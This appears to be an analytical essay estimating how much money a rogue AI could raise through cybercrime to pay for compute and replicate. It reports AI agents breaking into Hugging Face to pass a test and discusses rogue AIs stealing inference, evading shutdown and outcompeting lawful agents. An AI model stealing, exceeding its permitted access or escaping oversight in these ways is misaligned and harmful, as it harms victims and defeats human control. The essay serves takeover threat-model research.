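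The difference between the two interpretations depends partly on the task. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to keep stealing after it passes. But if somebody asks an agent to keep a website online indefinitely and then stops paying the bills, the task requires money every month. An agent that stuck to that task as persistently as OpenAI's agents stuck to theirs might start looking for an income, with no natural point at which to stop.

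## Whether the criminal record is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on compute that OpenAI paid for, so they can't show what an AI starting with nothing could obtain. The best evidence on that is still what human criminals have obtained, corrected for the ways in which an AI differs from them. The six cases suggest corrections in both directions:

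| Case | Feature | What limited the people | Would it limit an AI? | As a guide to an AI, the record is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conti | Labour | Too few recruits who were capable and safe to employ; later, victims who would not pay | Recruits, no; victims, yes | Too low, but only where labour was the narrowest stage |
| Spam pharmacies and password thieves | Human identities | Few willing banks, few mules | Yes, and more severely | Too high |
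| Truth Terminal | Legal personhood | Very little, because its human keeper could own things and sign contracts | Yes | Too high |
| Bybit theft | Use of the proceeds | Money spent outside the business; few victims who hold billions | Outside spending, hardly; rich victims, yes | Too low for growth, about right for the size of a theft |
| DarkSide | Aversion to detection | Fear of prison, of seizure and of losing partners | Prison, no; the other two, yes | Slightly too low |
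| Hugging Face intrusion | Conduct of AI agents | No people took part | It would have to pay for its own compute | No guide to income |

Counting the rows would not show whether the criminal record is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither, because some rows matter much more than others. A gang may earn nothing extra from a hundred more hackers but can lose all its income if it loses one bank.

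### What each bound requires

A crime earns no more than its narrowest stage allows. Suppose that a human gang obtains H dollars a month, and that an AI using the same method could handle a₁ dollars a month at one stage, a₂ at the next, and so on. The gang's record is then

- a lower bound for that AI if every a is at least H;
- an upper bound for that AI if any a is at most H.

What the gang obtained is a lower bound on what the AI could obtain if the AI can handle that amount at every stage, even if the gang could have handled more. If the gang obtained $1 million a month and could have laundered $5 million, an AI that can launder $1 million a month is good enough at that stage. If any stage limits the AI to less than $1 million, the lower bound fails. The $1 million is an upper bound if at least one stage, whichever it is, limits the AI to that amount or less.

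Both conditions assume that the AI uses the gang's method. An AI with several methods can choose the best, and its output is then

the largest, over all methods, of min(stages of that method)

Criminals' ransomware earnings might be an upper bound on what an AI could make from ransomware without limiting what it could gain by taking over cloud accounts instead.

### Names, bodies and confederates

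Americans reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to cybercrime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The figure comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects victims' complaints. IC3 attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company to send a payment. An AI could write the messages for both frauds, probably very well. But a company that believes a false invoice usually pays by bank transfer, which requires a receiving account that somebody owns.

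Lacking a body is less of a handicap to an AI in stealing money than one might expect. Some criminals rob cryptocurrency holders by force, but they took only $58 million that way in 2025, the record year, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Cryptocurrency thefts that year totalled more than $3.4 billion, according to Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025), and thieves took nearly all of it without going near a victim. Bodies matter more after the theft, when someone has to visit a bank or install a rack of chips.

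Accomplices are harder to do without. An analyst at Chainalysis, quoted in The Record, says North Korea's hackers launder money partly through informal Chinese networks. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that the number of wallets they used had grown from a handful to nearly 1,800 within a few years. That growth makes an AI's disadvantage smaller than it looks, since a business that serves many strangers might also serve an AI, though less reliably than it serves a state.

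The lower bound is most believable for modest thefts of cryptocurrency, where an AI could do the stealing itself and pay for servers in the same currency. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that hackers took more than $1 billion in the first half of the year, nearly $600 million of it for North Korea. Other thieves therefore took at least $400 million. An equally skilled AI could perhaps take as much as a typical one of these thieves, but nobody knows how much that is, because nobody knows how many people shared the $400 million.

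### Limits that apply only to people

The criminal record is not an upper bound on what an AI could obtain if the AI could widen the bottleneck that held the criminals back. Labour is the obvious candidate, but Conti spent so little of its ransom income on wages that free workers would not have made it much richer at the same number of attacks.

Past human crimes are also a poor upper bound on skill, because people keep surpassing them. North Korea's hackers took $1.5 billion from Bybit, about 18 times what they had taken from Bangladesh's central bank nine years earlier. Anyone who had treated the earlier theft as an upper bound would have been badly wrong, even about human hackers.

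An AI would also reinvest the money a criminal would spend on himself, so it would grow faster for as long as it could find compute to buy.

Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* estimates, from incomplete data, that less than 1 per cent of cyber incidents lead to an arrest. Prison may still deter career criminals, because their risk of arrest adds up over many crimes. If each crime carries an independent 1 per cent chance of arrest, somebody who commits 100 crimes has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of being arrested at least once. An AI could continue to the hundredth crime without fearing prison, but it would gain from doing so only if it could still collect and spend the money.

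### A hundred times the labour

The figures in this example are invented. A gang extorts companies in four stages, and the table gives the amount of money each stage could handle in a month. The last column gives the amounts after the gang's labour has grown a hundredfold.

| Stage | Gang | Gang with 100 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | $1 million | $100 million |
| Getting victims to pay | $3 million | $4 million |
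| Cashing out | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Spending | $10 million | $10 million |
| Output | $1 million | $2 million |

If labour increases a hundredfold, the capacity to break in rises a hundredfold too, because breaking in consists almost entirely of labour. More negotiators persuade a few more victims to pay, but most of those who refuse have reasons that no negotiator can change. More recruiters find more money mules, until willing people and careless banks run short. Cashing out replaces breaking in as the bottleneck, so output only doubles, and another hundredfold increase in labour would add very little.

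Ransomware as a whole followed a similar pattern in 2025. Attackers claimed 50 per cent more victims than in 2024, while the payments Chainalysis could trace fell from $892 million to about $820 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by between 33 and 39 per cent.

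The main reason was that a smaller share of victims paid. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts that share at 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. To get the same number of payments, attackers in 2025 needed about 2.7 times as many victims as in 2022. Chainalysis's own report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, quotes a researcher's conclusion that "attackers are working harder for diminishing returns".

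This wasn't an experiment, and attackers may also have chosen more victims because fewer were paying. Some groups also listed old victims again or claimed other groups' victims, so attacks probably rose by less than 50 per cent. Two years earlier, however, payments rose along with attacks. Banks' reports to the US Treasury showed 25 per cent more ransomware incidents in 2023 than in 2022 and 77 per cent more money paid, $1.1 billion in all, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). More attacks can therefore bring in more money while victims are willing to pay.

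Now suppose an AI takes up the gang's business. It has 100 times the gang's labour but no names, bodies or partners of its own, and it wants to spend the money on compute. The next table, also invented, shows the AI at three levels of skill.

| Stage | Below human skill | At human skill | Far above human skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | $2 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Getting victims to pay | $1 million | $3 million | $8 million |
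| Cashing out | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | $5 million |
| Buying compute | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Output | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | $4 million |
| The gang's $1 million is | Far too high | Slightly too high | Too low |

In the first column, each unit of the AI's labour is a fiftieth as productive as a human hacker's, but the AI has so much labour that it breaks into twice as many companies as the gang. It ends up with less than a third of the gang's money because it manages its mules badly and few sellers of compute will deal with it. With human skill, it comes close to the gang's income but has to hire all the identities it uses, whereas the gang's members already had their own. Far above human skill, it takes four times as much money as the gang, and buying compute becomes the main bottleneck.

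Between the least and the most skilled AI, the capacity to break in rises 5,000-fold, but output rises only about 13-fold because the example assumes that skill helps less at stages where other people can refuse. Someone who expects a superintelligence to take over would reject that assumption. Such an AI might persuade launderers and landlords as easily as it breaks into networks, or steal cryptocurrency without needing a victim to agree to pay. The disagreement about takeover may therefore be about how far intelligence can replace other people's cooperation, rather than how well an AI could hack. Criminal earnings can't settle that, because no criminal has been vastly more intelligent than the people whose cooperation he needed.

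### Missing crimes and missing failures

The record also has gaps, because many victims never report a crime and some never notice one. In a 2018 Gallup poll that Third Way cites, one in four American households had experienced cybercrime in the previous year, far more than the complaints made to the FBI would suggest. These gaps are a serious flaw in an upper bound, since the most successful thief may be one no victim has noticed. They matter less for large cryptocurrency thefts, which appear on a public ledger and which victims rarely fail to notice.

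The record also leaves out most people who tried and failed. Suppose 1,000 newcomers take up ransomware, ten make $1 million each, and the rest make nothing. A journalist who interviews the ten will find an average income of $1 million, but the average for all 1,000 is $10,000. Real figures have the same weakness. Chainalysis's report mentions a count of 85 active extortion groups in 2025, and dividing $820 million among them gives $9.6 million each. That average covers only groups active enough for analysts to notice, and a few of them probably took most of the money.

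Estimates of total losses have often relied on surveys, which tend to exaggerate. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Researchers ask 1,000 people what they lost and multiply the average by the population. If one person claims, unchecked, to have lost $50,000 and everybody else lost nothing, the average is $50, which across 200 million adults becomes a national loss of $10 billion.

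Large errors of this kind nearly always raise the total, because a person can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report a loss below zero. Researchers on the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft discarded two answers out of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. Victims may also be more willing than others to take part. If half of the victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else, the sample will contain up to five times the true proportion of victims.

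Surveys estimate proportions more reliably than sums, because one extreme answer can't distort a count very much. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), which draws on several studies of victims, found that about half of all property crime was online, by both value and volume.

Even an accurate figure for losses can be a bad estimate of criminals' income. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost about $2.5 billion, three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year. The value of lost production doesn't go to the attacker, so an AI couldn't spend it on compute.

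### Criminal income beside lawful investment

Figures based on payments are a better guide, and even the largest look small compared with what companies spend on AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four firms planned to invest 77 per cent more than in 2025. Most of the rows below overlap, so they should not be added up.

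| | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ransomware payments, 2025 | $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion | 0.1% |
| Stolen cryptocurrency, 2025 | $3.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Stolen cryptocurrency, first half of 2026 | Over $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Reported American losses to cybercrime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 3% |
| Cryptocurrency laundered for all kinds of crime, 2025 | $82 billion | 11% |

Ransomware and stolen cryptocurrency brought in about $4.2 billion in 2025. At their planned rate for 2026, the four firms invest that much in just over two days. Some of that investment goes to land, buildings and ordinary servers, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates their lead in AI chips.

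An AI could be dangerous without spending more than Google. At $3 per chip per hour, $4.2 billion would rent 160,000 high-end chips for a year. But to get all of that money, the AI would have to replace every ransomware group in the world and North Korea. Even a tenth of it would make the AI one of the most successful criminals in history.

The American figure also suggests that the range of $15 billion to $60 billion is now too low for cybercrime worldwide. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so if losses elsewhere are in proportion, the total is about $84 billion. The total would be higher if it included unreported crime, and lower if criminals prefer American victims. Running 300 million copies of an AI at $100 a month each would still cost more than four times $84 billion.

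### Whether a fugitive could keep up

In a 2024 forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that the main question is whether an AI can steadily earn more than its chips cost, because the number of copies would then grow exponentially until something stopped it. He thought an AI that could also adapt to avoid shutdown would soon be impossible to remove, since it could spread again from any one place where it survived.

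One commenter replied that such an AI would live at the fringes of society. It would have to fight off attempts to find it while improving as fast as the leading developers, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would also have to deceive the police. Meanwhile, companies would be giving millions of other AIs access to sensitive work, and he thought those were a greater danger.

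The planned investment figures support him. If the lawful owners' compute grew by 77 per cent a year, in line with their spending, an AI whose compute grew by 50 per cent a year would shrink relative to them by about 15 per cent a year.

Another commenter thought a rogue AI might get more compute than the developers, because it could steal machines while the developers obeyed the law. He suggested that an AI that was good at hacking might take over more than 90 per cent of the internet. But most computers on the internet have no high-end AI chips, and the owners of those that do would notice if the chips stopped doing their work. The AI might also steal the developers' latest models and avoid the cost of training, but it would still need somewhere to run them.

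Running a large model takes more than a few chips. Participants in the debate considered a model with 10 terabytes of weights, spread across 20 servers with eight chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, those 160 chips cost about $350,000 a month. Many copies could share the chips, so each copy might be cheap, but the AI would need the whole sum before it could run the first one. The three servers that one participant rented without an identity check would hold less than a sixth of such a model. A smaller model would fit on them but would probably be less capable.

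That participant's side still has a good case that governments could not cut off every chip, because so many are already in private hands. But most of the ways it suggests for the AI to get more chips rely on human helpers, who would buy them in shops, accept deliveries or set up a company to place orders. Blocking payments would then be hard for the same reason that stopping money mules is hard, and the AI's growth would depend on how many helpers it could find and trust.

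The two sides came closest to agreement on what would happen if lawful developers slowed down. A rogue AI that didn't slow down might catch up, which could make a pause less attractive. The sceptic answered that governments able to agree on a pause could also agree to restrict rogue agents severely. His opponent thought restricting rogue agents would be harder than pausing lawful projects, which have employees and an address, and guessed that capable rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

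### Competition for the same income

Rogue AIs would compete with lawful ones for both customers and chips. A commenter under Segerie's post pointed out that before an AI can support itself, companies will be able to own AIs that do the same work, and the companies will keep the profit. As more companies do this, the price of AI services will fall or the price of compute will rise until the two are about equal, leaving little profit for an AI working for itself.

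If the agent that costs $1,200 a month to run earns $3,000 a month from some service, other people will set up similar agents, and its income will fall towards $1,200. A rogue agent that also loses $300 a month in closed accounts needs $1,500, so the lawful agents will drive it out of business. If it steals its inference, its running costs fall to $480. With the $300 in losses, it then needs only $780 a month and can undercut all the lawful agents until someone notices the theft. Competition would therefore favour rogue agents that steal over those that try to work honestly.

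Thieves also face competition. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the average price that brokers charged for access to a company's network fell from about $1,427 to $439, according to figures in Chainalysis's report, which cites AI-assisted tools among the causes. An agent with a monthly bill of $1,200 could once have paid it with one sale but would now need three. Full control of a large company's network still sells for a high price, so the fall in prices would hurt an exceptionally skilled AI less than an average one.

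### A record that keeps changing

Criminals also use AI, so their earnings no longer reflect human labour alone. In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and received 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Victims often can't tell whether a message came from an AI, so the true share could be much higher.

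AI has also begun to change who can commit these crimes. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, describes FunkSec, a group with little apparent technical ability that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group in 2024. AI wrote much of its code. One person with an AI agent can increasingly do work that criminals used to divide among specialists, which makes human criminals more like the AI in the takeover argument. But they still have legal identities and friends, so their success with AI is better evidence of its value as labour than of its ability to manage alone.

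Defenders are also adapting. Companies recover from attacks more quickly and have more legal reasons not to pay ransoms. Google Cloud's security researchers expect falling profits to push some ransomware groups towards other ways of making money from the networks they enter. Banks and companies that have spent years dealing with criminals' AI agents will be better prepared for an agent that has no owner.

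Some of the changes would help a rogue AI. It would find larger laundering networks, more services that accept cryptocurrency, and sellers who are used to dealing with software. There were more confirmed cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, although less was stolen because the 2025 total included the Bybit theft. An estimate of what an AI could obtain therefore needs a date. Nearly four in five ransomware victims paid in 2022, and a forecast of an AI's income based on that rate would have assumed almost three times as many payments as the same number of attacks produced three years later.
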